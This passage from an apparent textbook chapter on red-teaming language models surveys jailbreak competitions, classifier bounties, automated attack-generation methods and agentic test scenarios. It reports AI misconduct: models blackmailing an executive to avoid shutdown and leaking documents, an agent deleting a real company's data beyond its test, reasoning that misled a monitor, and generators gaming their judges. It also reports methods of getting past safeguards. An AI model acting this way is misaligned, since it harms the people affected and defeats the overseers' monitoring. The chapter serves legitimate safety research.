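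Models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to break at every size, but they often stayed harmless by being evasive. The same test would reward a useless system, such as a shop assistant that dodged every question about refunds, so a red team also needs to measure how often a system refuses ordinary requests.

The researchers checked whether differences between testers could explain their results. Some testers were much better at breaking models than others, and some tried to cause worse harm. The main patterns remained after the researchers controlled for both differences statistically.

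### Competitions and bounties

Ganguli and colleagues let testers pursue almost any harmful response and relied heavily on the testers' own opinions of whether they had succeeded. Later exercises set narrower goals, such as making an agent send private data to an outsider. A program can check whether an agent took a forbidden action, and an automated judge can compare an answer with a marking scheme. Organisers also began to pay for success rather than participation, which gives testers a reason to keep working on difficult targets.

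Gray Swan, a company that hosts public contests for breaking AI systems, ran one on AI agents from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), testers attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs for a share of $171,800. An automated judge gave the first verdict, and testers could appeal to human experts from AISI.

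Dziemian and colleagues reported on a later Gray Swan competition with 13 models, 41 scenarios and $40,000 in prizes. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep its final response from revealing this to the user.

Anthropic's two exercises tested its constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all harmful questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues describe one exercise, a two-month bounty for selected testers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results of the other, a week-long public demonstration in February 2025.

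| Exercise | People | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent competition, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 successes |
| Agent competition, Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 successes |
| Classifier bounty, Sharma and colleagues | 183 active | About 4,720 hours | 113 reports, none with full answers to all ten questions |
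| Classifier demonstration, Anthropic | 339 | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | Four people passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |

In both agent competitions, a little over 3% of attempts succeeded, although this rate depends on how the organisers count attempts. The rate also varied widely between models. In the later competition, it was 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5.

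In the spring 2025 competition, testers broke every model on every target behaviour. In the later competition, Claude Opus 4.5 withstood every attempt in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. This may reflect progress, but it's unclear how much, because the later competition had far fewer attempts, used different scenarios and also required testers to hide the attack.

To make comparisons within each competition fairer, the organisers hid the models' names so that testers couldn't concentrate on a famous one. However, OpenAI's o3 joined the first competition late, when testers had already spent weeks learning what worked. The organisers say its late entry may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it.

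In the later competition, the ratio of successes to attempts stayed roughly constant for every model. Testers evidently kept finding ways to succeed, though not necessarily new flaws. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so slightly reworded copies of an attack counted separately. One person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The 8,648 successes may therefore come from far fewer weaknesses.

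These competitions are now held regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026 and describes a three-week public bounty in which people attack agents running in the software that real products use. Reflection calls the bounty the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date, though it is also one of the sponsors.

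The classifier bounty gave testers a harder target, and its results depend heavily on the pass mark. An answer passed if it earned at least half the score of an average answer from a model without safeguards. Nine reports passed on more than six of the ten questions, but none passed on more than five when the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave. The results also depend on the choice of questions, since over 30 reports passed on the easiest question at the lower mark and only four passed on the hardest.

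Many of the best reports exploited the marking scheme rather than beating the classifiers. Some testers obtained very long answers that earned points through length. Others reworded the question so innocently that the answer was probably much less useful to an attacker. The exercise also uncovered a programming error that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. The error let testers receive up to 128 tokens, or short pieces of text, after a classifier had flagged the output as harmful.

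The bounty system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a practical product. The public demonstration was easier for attackers than real use in two ways. An automated grader told them whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the instructions, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of repairing weaknesses as they appeared. However, a week is a short time for a determined attacker. Nobody got past the system in the first five days, but four people did in the last two.

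### How much expert time does a success take?

Uesato and colleagues measured their search by the number of episodes needed to find a failure, while human red teams usually measure theirs by working time. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI states that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, though this took longer for some models and types of request. For biological misuse, the time needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

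An increase like that could deter a casual user, but it offers less protection against an organised group, because 40 times ten minutes is still less than seven hours. The increase was also measured in only one comparison between two models, in a field that developers give particular attention, so it doesn't show that models resist every kind of misuse 40 times better.

"Hours per success" can mean the time the successful testers worked, or the time all testers worked divided by the number of successes. In the classifier demonstration, testers worked about 3,700 hours in total and found one universal jailbreak, though the winning team may have needed only a small part of that time. A developer judging what one skilled attacker could do needs the first figure. The second, which includes the hours of testers who failed, is more useful for estimating how much effort a whole crowd of attackers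 would need.

The number of hours is also a rough estimate. Sharma and colleagues calculated it from usage logs and adjusted it using testers' own reports, which they warned may have made it too high. Their 90% confidence interval ran from 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

Anthropic then tested newer versions of its safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the versions mainly by successes per query, because testers had spent different amounts of effort on each. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

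| Safeguard | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage version that needs less computing power | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The second system's rate is less than half the first's, but testers found only 15 vulnerabilities in the two systems combined, and the second system received about a quarter of the queries. If the two were equally easy to break and each vulnerability were found independently, testers would find two or fewer of the 15 in the second system about 25% of the time. The result fits the researchers' claim of an improvement but can't establish it alone.

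The time figures are even less certain. Testers found four attacks that each got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. They found one such attack on the second system, after 100 hours, but a single success is weak evidence of how long the next tester would need.

In the bounty on the two-stage system, no tester found an attack that got all eight answers in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's 569,000 queries did not make up for the difference in skill and tools. After further changes to the system, testers spent over 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak.

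### What developers report about new models

Developers often describe this kind of testing in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks that they publish at release. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, went through internal and external jailbreak testing, followed by fixes. It reran attacks found in earlier testing to check that they no longer worked, and used automated attackers to look for new weaknesses. It concludes that Astra is significantly more robust than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

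OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share Astra didn't refuse was about one-fifth of Sol's. This is good evidence of progress on those requests, but a refusal rate doesn't measure how long an outside expert would need to find a request that works.

The chapter on agents in one of Anthropic's system cards has a section on external red-teaming and another on a live bug bounty covering several ways of using the model. An invited team can study a system closely before release, while a bounty brings in people the developer might not have thought to invite. Readers could compare either with the exercises above only if the developer stated how many people took part, how long they worked, what access they had and what counted as a success.

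### Who should do the testing?

A developer has good reason to use both outside testers and its own staff. Outside experts can recognise failures that a general tester would miss. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their crowdworkers could judge answers about weapons or illegal drugs, and suggested asking specialist organisations to test such subjects. But Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a class of successful attacks that did not appear among the crowdworkers' 38,961 attacks.

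People who would be harmed by a failure can also notice things that others overlook. In the 2022 study, testers decided for themselves what was harmful. Of the 115 who completed a demographic survey, 94 identified as white, three as Asian and one as Hispanic, and nobody was under 25. Discrimination was one of the most common subjects of the attacks, yet hardly any of these respondents could judge abuse of Asian or Hispanic people from personal experience. A more varied group of testers might have tried different attacks or rated the responses differently. The researchers couldn't check this because the survey was anonymous and they couldn't link it to the attacks.

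Payments to testers can be a small part of the cost of outside testing. The crowdworkers in the 2022 study cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. The prize fund for the spring 2025 agent competition came to less than $3 per success, excluding the cost of building the scenarios, running the models and judging the results. Anthropic paid $95,000 during a bounty in which nobody fully succeeded. It learned about the implementation error and the weak marking scheme, but a small developer might struggle to justify the expense.

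Secrecy is harder to resolve. Ganguli and colleagues noted that organisations have strong reasons to keep their findings private, since failures can be embarrassing and attackers can reuse the findings. They published their own data while acknowledging that someone could use it to train a more harmful model. Dziemian and colleagues were more cautious. They gave their full data to the British and US government institutes, and each developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, which anyone can download. They publicly released 95 attacks on one open-weight model, none of which worked on the closed commercial models. This lowers the risk of misuse, but most researchers can't examine the evidence behind the published success rates.

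The work can also distress the people who do it. Ganguli and colleagues warned testers about the material, let them choose their topics and encouraged breaks. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it. Specialists in online safety had advised paying by the hour, because quotas add to the stress. The researchers paid reviewers at least $20 an hour, but paid most attack writers a fixed amount per set of five conversations.

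In an optional survey, reviewers rated how upset they felt on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average was 0.31. Only 15 people responded, and anyone who had found the work unbearable may already have left. The average is also of limited use for planning a test with affected groups, because a racist response may hurt a tester it targets far more than it hurts other reviewers.

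## How do programs search for prompts that make a model fail?

A language model can write hundreds of thousands of test questions in place of a human red team, while a second program checks the responses for failures. This makes it practical to search on a larger scale than any human team could, but the search tends to keep producing questions similar to the first ones that worked.

### The automated loop

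An automated red team has four parts. A generator, usually a language model, writes a prompt. The target model responds. A judge scores the response, with higher scores for worse behaviour. An update rule then uses the score to change what the generator writes next, for example by showing it the prompts that worked or by training it to write more like them. (Gradient-based search works differently, using access to the target's internal parameters to calculate which small changes to a prompt would make a chosen response more likely.)

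Most of these programs try to maximise some version of

E[r(x, y)] + λ × V

Here x is a prompt from the generator, y is the target's response, and r(x, y) is the judge's score. E is the average over the generator's prompts and the target's responses to them. V measures how varied the prompts are, and λ sets the weight given to that variety.

If the judge gives 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, a prompt's average score is its failure probability, f(x). Maximising the first term alone therefore searches only for failures and keeps repeating the most effective prompt. The second term penalises repetition, so the search accepts a somewhat lower failure probability to get a different kind of prompt.

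Suppose the shop's automated red team has already found that the model invents refund terms when a customer claims to have been promised something earlier. The generator proposes three new messages. For each message, the program takes the judge's score and subtracts λ times the message's similarity to the closest earlier prompt. It keeps the message with the highest result. The numbers are invented.

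| Message | Judge's score | Similarity | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded claim of an earlier promise | 0.90 | 0.95 | **0.90** | 0.425 | −3.85 |
| Refund question about gift cards | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | **0.50** | −0.40 |
| Question about parking | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | **−0.20** |

With no variety term, the program keeps the reworded claim, which reveals almost nothing new. At λ = 0.5 it keeps the gift-card question, which fails less often but points to a second flaw. At λ = 5 it keeps the parking question, which is new but useless. The gift-card question is the sensible choice, and any λ between 0.4 and about 3.7 selects it in this example, but a tester wouldn't know that range in advance.

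### The starting point: Perez and colleagues, 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) ran this loop on a chatbot made from Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. The paper came out months before ChatGPT, and the chatbot relied on a hand-written prompt to keep it polite, so the chatbot's failure rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. Most later work on trained generators still starts from this paper.

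Gopher was also the generator. The judge was a smaller version of Gopher that the researchers had trained to recognise offensive replies. They tried four ways of producing questions, and each after the first built on the results of an earlier one.

The first was zero-shot generation, in which the generator was given no examples. The researchers gave it the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue, repeating this until they had half a million different questions. The method had no update rule, yet 18,444 of the questions (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

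In few-shot generation, they put five of those questions into the generator's prompt as examples, favouring the ones that had drawn offensive replies. The chance of picking a question was proportional to e^(r/T), where r was the judge's probability that the reply was offensive and T was 0.1. A question with r = 1 was about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0. The share of offensive replies rose to 7.7%.

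For supervised learning, they trained the generator on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. They went through this data only once so that the generator wouldn't memorise it. The rate rose slightly further, to 8.7%.

Finally, they trained the supervised version with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each question according to the judge's score for how offensive the reply was. To stop the generator from settling on one question, they added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its word probabilities had moved from where they started. They tried three penalty strengths.

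| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Overlap between questions (Self-BLEU) | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
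| People trying to provoke a chatbot | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

At the weakest penalty, the success rate was 42.3%, about eleven times the zero-shot rate of 3.7%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot often replied offensively when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and the generator had converged on variations of that question. Weakening the penalty has much the same effect as raising the exponent in the proposal family from active testing. The 42.3% mostly measures failures on one kind of question, while the 3.7% is a fair estimate of the failure rate on the questions that Gopher tends to write, though not on real users' questions.

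A higher success rate didn't always reduce variety. With a generator of only 7 billion parameters, few-shot prompting raised the rate from 4.3% to 13.4% and barely changed either measure of variety. But the share of questions that were themselves offensive, which neither measure captures, rose from 4.8% to 36.1%, so part of the gain came from asking ruder questions.

The programs and the human provocateurs also found different things. Of the 100 noun phrases in the generated questions that most often led to offensive replies, 35 never appeared in the human-written questions. Changing the judge could make the loop look for other failures. The researchers found 1,709 replies that contained a run of 13 words from Gopher's training data. They also used a simple text pattern to find phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies to questions written to elicit them, and some of those numbers belonged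 to real people.

### Rewarding new prompts

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, suggest two reasons why reinforcement learning loses variety: once a few prompts succeed, training makes them more and more likely until the generator writes little else, and the objective doesn't reward new prompts. A stronger KL penalty restores some variety, but only by keeping the generator close to a model that wasn't very good at red-teaming.

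Their generator maximises

E[r(y) − β × KL − λ_E × log π(x) + λ₁ × B₁(x) + λ₂ × B₂(x)]

where π(x) is the probability that the generator writes prompt x. The term −log π(x) is large for unlikely prompts, so it rewards randomness. B₁ and B₂ are novelty rewards, which compare x with every prompt that the generator has written during training. B₁ falls when x shares word sequences with earlier prompts. B₂ falls when x resembles them in meaning, which the program judges from embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. Each repetition of a trick therefore earns less than the one before.

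Adding randomness helped much less than rewarding novelty, because a generator can choose at random among the same few old prompts. The researchers found that even a high sampling temperature of 2.0 gave less variety than novelty rewards at a temperature of 0.7. Rewarding variety in the target's responses also didn't help much, because the generator could get varied responses from prompts it had already used many times.

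With novelty rewards, a generator with only 137 million parameters produced more varied prompts against two instruction-following models and drew more toxic responses than it did with plain reinforcement learning. The researchers think wider exploration helped it find hard-to-reach failures. They then targeted Llama 2 7B Chat, a safety-trained model that had produced no toxic responses on a fixed benchmark. The generator found 196 prompts that drew responses the judge classified as toxic.

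That count is somewhat doubtful, because the responses in the four exchanges printed in the paper's main text read like muddled refusals. In the one with the highest toxicity score, 94%, the model politely explains that becoming a doctor isn't realistic for a language model. If the other 192 are similar, the generator was better at finding mistakes by the judge than by the target.

Novelty rewards also need careful tuning, since a large weight can make them count for more than the judge's score. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), rewards for novelty in meaning encourage variety at first but work less well as training goes on.

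### Keeping the best prompt of each kind

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) keeps its prompts varied by storing them in an archive outside the generator. For the safety tests, the archive is a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, by ten attack styles, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

In each round, the program picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose prompts work badly. A language model called the mutator rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new cell's risk category and then its style. If the result is too similar to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise, the target model responds to it, and a judge compares this response with the target's response to the prompt already in the cell. The program keeps whichever prompt produced the more harmful response.

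The method adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm from 2015. MAP-Elites changes a solution and then assigns the result to a cell, according to the pseudocode in *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later paper on the same approach. Samvelyan and colleagues choose the cell first, which avoids relying on a classifier that might put prompts in the wrong cell and stops the mutator from neglecting whole categories.

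The program moves prompts between cells because a prompt that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another. In tests of this idea against Llama 2 7B Chat, the full method did better than a version that ignored the archive and wrote each prompt from scratch, and better than a version that rewrote prompts only within their own cells.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. These figures aren't comparable to the 42.3% in Perez and colleagues' experiment, because they cover only the 100 prompts left after the program discarded nearly everything else it tried, while the 42.3% covers everything the generator wrote.

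A developer can quickly see from a full archive which combinations of topic and style still make the model fail. But people chose the twenty labels, so the archive has no cell for a flaw that fits none of them. One combination may also cover several different flaws, and the archive keeps only one of them.

### Giving the generator thousands of goals

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI point out in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that people must specify how the entries in such an archive should vary. They had a language model write thousands of goals, then trained one generator to pursue all of them.

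The judge answers a different yes-or-no question for each goal. If the goal is to make the target urge the user to exercise every day, the question is whether the response urges daily exercise. The generator's reward is the probability the judge assigns to "yes". A trick that gets the target to say one thing may not get it to say another, so the generator can earn more reward by keeping several.

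Many attacks still used the same template with a different subject. The researchers therefore gave the generator five attempts at each goal, with access to its earlier attempts and their results. From the second attempt on, they rewarded it more when the new attempt differed more from the most similar earlier one. They measured similarity on the embeddings after removing the part that reflected the goals, so that changing the subject wouldn't count as a change of style.

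They also multiplied the parts of the reward instead of adding them, which leaves no λ to set. In the shop example, multiplying each judge's score by one minus the similarity gives 0.045 for the reworded claim, 0.48 for the gift-card question and 0.048 for the parking question. The parking question's novelty can't make up for its low judge's score.

They tested generators the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. In the first test, an attack succeeded if OpenAI's moderation classifier rated the response unsafe.

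| Method | Success rate | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty rewards from Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Generated goals, repeated attempts, reward for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

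The new method succeeds somewhat less often than plain reinforcement learning, but its attacks are much more varied. The comparison with novelty rewards is less certain, because the success rate with novelty rewards varied widely across three training runs (69%, plus or minus 42 points). The attacks found with novelty rewards also looked fairly uniform to a human reader, although they scored higher on variety than those from plain reinforcement learning.

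But the generators' prompts rarely achieved their specific goals. By the judge's assessment, the success rate was 15% for the single-attempt version and only 3% for the versions with repeated attempts. The reward averaged the judge's score with the moderation classifier's score, and the generator mainly learned to raise the classifier's score because any unsafe response would do so. A developer would therefore learn much less about which of the 654 test goals the target would fulfil than the 79% to 89% figures suggest.

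The second test gives better evidence that the goals help. It used indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. No general classifier can recognise success at this kind of attack, so the goal question was the only measure. The three trained versions succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for prompting with one example, and their attacks were nearly as varied overall.

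### Spending fewer queries

Reinforcement learning needs many responses from the target, which is a problem if each response costs money or the provider limits access. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, limited their program to a fixed number of queries. Their method is the closest to active testing of the automated methods here, because it uses a surrogate to choose from a pool of candidate prompts.

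The program first sends the target randomly chosen prompts. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model which assumes that prompts with similar embeddings will get similar scores from the judge. The Gaussian process predicts a score for every untested prompt and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program sends the target the most promising prompts, refits the Gaussian process to all the results so far, and repeats until the budget runs out.

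The most promising prompt is the one with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which its score would beat a bar set by earlier results, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the bar is 0.40. The surrogate predicts 0.35 for one prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.20 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The first has an expected improvement of about 0.004 and the second about 0.079. The program tries the second, even though its predicted score is lower, because that prediction is so uncertain that the actual score could be far above the bar.

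Lee and colleagues add variety by subtracting a weighted measure of how much a prompt overlaps with the failures already found. The program can calculate this overlap exactly from the text, so the surrogate has to predict only the judge's score. The bar does not depend on how offensive a failure is, so the program keeps collecting failures when an ordinary optimiser would try to beat the highest score so far.

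The surrogate can also use information that doesn't require querying the target, such as the offensiveness of the prompt. In four pools of prompts, a prompt's offensiveness correlated with the score of the reply, with coefficients between 0.24 and 0.46.

A second version of the method replaces words in promising prompts, so it can find prompts outside the pool that make the model fail. With 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B, an early chatbot, and a pool of a million machine-written utterances, it found more than three times as many failures as the other methods, and they were more varied.

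Unlike an active tester, the program always takes the highest-ranked prompts instead of drawing at random, so its results can't be reweighted to estimate the average. Its savings may also be smaller on current models. If safety training makes a model refuse a plain request but not a disguised one with the same meaning, prompts that the surrogate treats as similar can have very different results.

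### A generator for unfamiliar goals

Most of these programs looked for toxic or unsafe text, because classifiers for it already existed. A company with a coding assistant may care more about whether the assistant recommends software packages that don't exist, which an attacker can exploit. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) set out to build a generator that could take such a goal in plain English and write attacks for it, even if it hadn't been trained on that goal.

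The researchers, at the chip company NVIDIA, trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, as the generator. For each goal, a much larger model from the same family listed specific examples and ways to disguise the request, and wrote five yes-or-no questions for the judge. Combining the examples with the disguises gave 36,220 training prompts. The generator's reward was 1 if an attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, with a penalty of 0.2 for output that contained no readable attack.

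The training goals were mostly kinds of abusive text, such as insults, threats and slurs. The researchers held out other goals for testing, including malware and invented packages in Python, Ruby and Rust. During training, the generator attacked one of three models: Qwen3-8B itself, Google's Gemma 3 12B or Mixtral 8x22B. The judge was either Qwen3-8B or the model under attack, and the latter generally worked better.

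| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar goals | 33.89% | 85% |
| Unfamiliar goals | 20.87% | 29.35% |

The gain on unfamiliar goals is much smaller, but it is better evidence of a general skill. For familiar goals, the final judge used the same kind of generated questions that had supplied the rewards. For unfamiliar goals, the researchers used separate detectors, which are programs that search a response for telltale patterns, so the generator had to succeed at a new task by a measure it had never trained on.

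Another version of the generator reached 37.8% on the unfamiliar goals, but 29.35% is the safer figure to quote because it comes from the version the researchers had picked as best using only familiar goals. A developer with a new goal and no reliable detector would have to choose the same way.

Three passes through the training data gave the best results on familiar goals, but success on some unfamiliar goals peaked earlier, which suggests that the generator was becoming too specialised. On a few unfamiliar goals, it never succeeded, before or after training. The generated instructions had drifted from what the detector checked for, so the generator was doing a slightly different task.

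Loss of variety is still a problem in this work. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those from the best trained models. Adding a reward for variety improved variety and success on unfamiliar goals in one setting, but with the best settings from the main experiment, training collapsed and the generator became nearly useless. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each setting, so both results are tentative.

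The finished generators were tested only against Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the largest commercial models. Other programs extend the loop from single prompts to agents that probe a model over many steps.

### When the generator fools the judge

A generator receives the same reward for a real failure as for a harmless response that the judge misclassifies as a failure. The judge's rare mistakes stay rare in a random sample, but a search that finds one will keep producing prompts that trigger it, just as Perez and colleagues' generator kept producing questions about invisibility. The measured success rate will then rise even though the target's responses are harmless.

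Padmakumar and colleagues ran an early experiment with malware as the only goal. Their detector couldn't tell malicious code from ordinary code, so it only checked whether the response contained code. The generator learned to ask for a "script for security purposes", which usually produced code and so counted as a success. When the generator's instructions included an example attack, it sometimes copied the example.

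Beutel and colleagues used many goals, each with its own set of questions, and found no significant exploitation of loopholes in the rewards. They suspect that the variety of rewards made any one loophole less useful. They also had some encouraging but anecdotal evidence that narrow questions help, though they still regard the problem as unsolved.

A generator can also raise its variety score without finding a new kind of attack. Beutel and colleagues' generator could do this by adding arbitrary text to an attack, which made two copies of the same idea look different. They had to penalise long prompts to discourage this.

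A judge can also learn a misleading pattern from its training data. Perez and colleagues noticed that their judge labelled the generator's questions offensive about 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. In the judge's training conversations, the human provocateurs had always spoken first, so the judge had learned to associate odd-numbered turns with offence. The difference disappeared when the researchers put "Hello" before each question, which moved the question to the second turn.

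One defence is to make the judge compare two responses instead of scoring one. Samvelyan and colleagues did this for their archive because language models agree with people more often on comparisons than on scores, and because the search can't improve once a score reaches the top of a fixed scale. To decide how many of the final prompts worked, they also used GPT-4, which wasn't part of the search. On 100 examples, it agreed with human raters 81% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other (83%). But a second judge catches the first one's errors only where the two make different mistakes, and this agreement rate doesn't show how accurate the judge would be against a generator trained to fool it.

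Perez and colleagues recommend treating the judge's findings as candidates for people or other classifiers to check. This removes false alarms, but it can't recover failures that the judge missed. Many of the malware attacks that Padmakumar and colleagues' detector marked as unsuccessful had produced code, some of it in languages that the detector didn't recognise. When the judge misses a success during training, the generator gets no reward for it, so training doesn't steer it towards similar prompts. If the judge gives a score, lowering the threshold for calling a response harmful would catch more of these cases, but it would also give people more false alarms to read.

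## How are worst-case scenarios built for models that act over many steps?

Automated red teams mostly search for a single prompt or short conversation that gets a bad reply from the model. An agent, which acts through tools, can also cause harm after hundreds of ordinary steps, in circumstances that no single message describes. To test an agent, a red team has to build a whole situation and let the agent act in it.

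### Why one prompt is too small

In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. According to Anthropic's review, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then came across a real company with almost the same name, which it could reach because a setup error had left the test environment connected to the internet. Over the next hundred actions it downloaded that company's user records and deleted an account.

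The prompt didn't mention the real company, and a tester who stopped after a thousand actions would have seen nothing wrong. The failure depended on what the model had already tried, what it happened to find and how its tools responded. So for an agent, the test case x is the whole staged situation, and f(x) is the chance that the model takes a forbidden action during the run.

Long runs make repeated testing slow. The runs that went wrong in Anthropic's tests took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 10 hours each, the 59 trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when f(x) = 0.05 would take 590 hours.

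The judge also has to look at what the agent did, because the agent's own account can mislead. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing in its reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring programs over the log, and the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

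### The parts of a scenario

A scenario needs a role, a goal, an environment, a source of pressure or temptation, and an action that counts as failure. In a harmless example, the shop from the earlier sections has now given its model tools for looking up orders, messaging the manager and paying refunds.

- **Role:** the model is the shop's refund agent and may pay up to £50 without the manager's approval.
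- **Goal:** clear forty refund requests by five o'clock.
- **Environment:** a copy of the order database, the refund policy, an inbox and a payment tool that moves no real money.
- **Pressure:** one customer is owed £80, the manager isn't answering, and the payment tool will accept two payments of £40.
- **Failure:** the payment log shows more than £50 paid on one order without approval.

The agent can stay honest by leaving the request open with a note for the manager. If every option were bad, a failure would show only that the model picked one of them.

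Suppose the agent splits the payment in 30 of 100 runs. The team then changes one part of the scenario at a time and runs each version 100 times.

| Version | Runs with a split payment |
|---|---|
| Original | 30 |
| No deadline | 28 |
| Role changed to "trainee refund agent" | 27 |
| Manager answers within a minute | 4 |
| Policy says the £50 limit covers the whole order | 3 |

The deadline makes no visible difference, though it looked like the obvious source of pressure. With 100 runs per version, the gap between two rates near 30% has a standard error of about 6.4 percentage points, so the team can't distinguish between rates of 27%, 28% and 30%. The agent splits the payment when it can't get approval and the rule leaves room for an excuse. The last two changes each remove one of these conditions, and each nearly stops the splitting. The shop can fix this by rewriting a sentence of its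 policy.

Changing one part of the scenario at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of parts. For example, the deadline might matter a great deal once the policy is clear, and the team would have to remove both the ambiguity and the deadline to find out.

Anthropic did the same kind of experiment on the Opus 4.7 incident, using a method called resampling. It restarted the model from a point in the log just before the attack, edited one piece of evidence and recorded what the model did next. With the log unedited, the model went on to engage the real company's systems in about 69% of reruns. Adding a domain registration record that showed the business was several years old left this at about 67%. Adding a banner to the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model read data rather than changing it. A firm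 note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already written that the site was real, so more proof of that made little difference, but it had never checked whether it had permission.

### The blackmail experiment

The best-known scenarios of this kind come from an Anthropic study, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025). In one, the model manages email at a fictional company and has a harmless business goal. The emails show that an executive will shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon and that he is having an affair. The model fails the test if it writes a message threatening to expose him.

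Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current ones. In a second scenario, some models leaked confidential documents to a competitor.

The researchers varied two sources of pressure, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction. Either one was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models. With neither present, every model simply processed the email, so the compromising information alone was not enough. Instructions forbidding such behaviour made it less common but didn't eliminate it.

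Critics objected that the situation was contrived, since the emails put a secret, a deadline and a motive side by side, and every honest option had failed. The researchers acknowledged much of this. They had deliberately closed off the alternatives, and a model might use the affair simply because its mention in the story seemed to call for it. They also knew of no such case in real use. They replied that something similar could still happen, and becomes more likely as companies give agents more work and more access.

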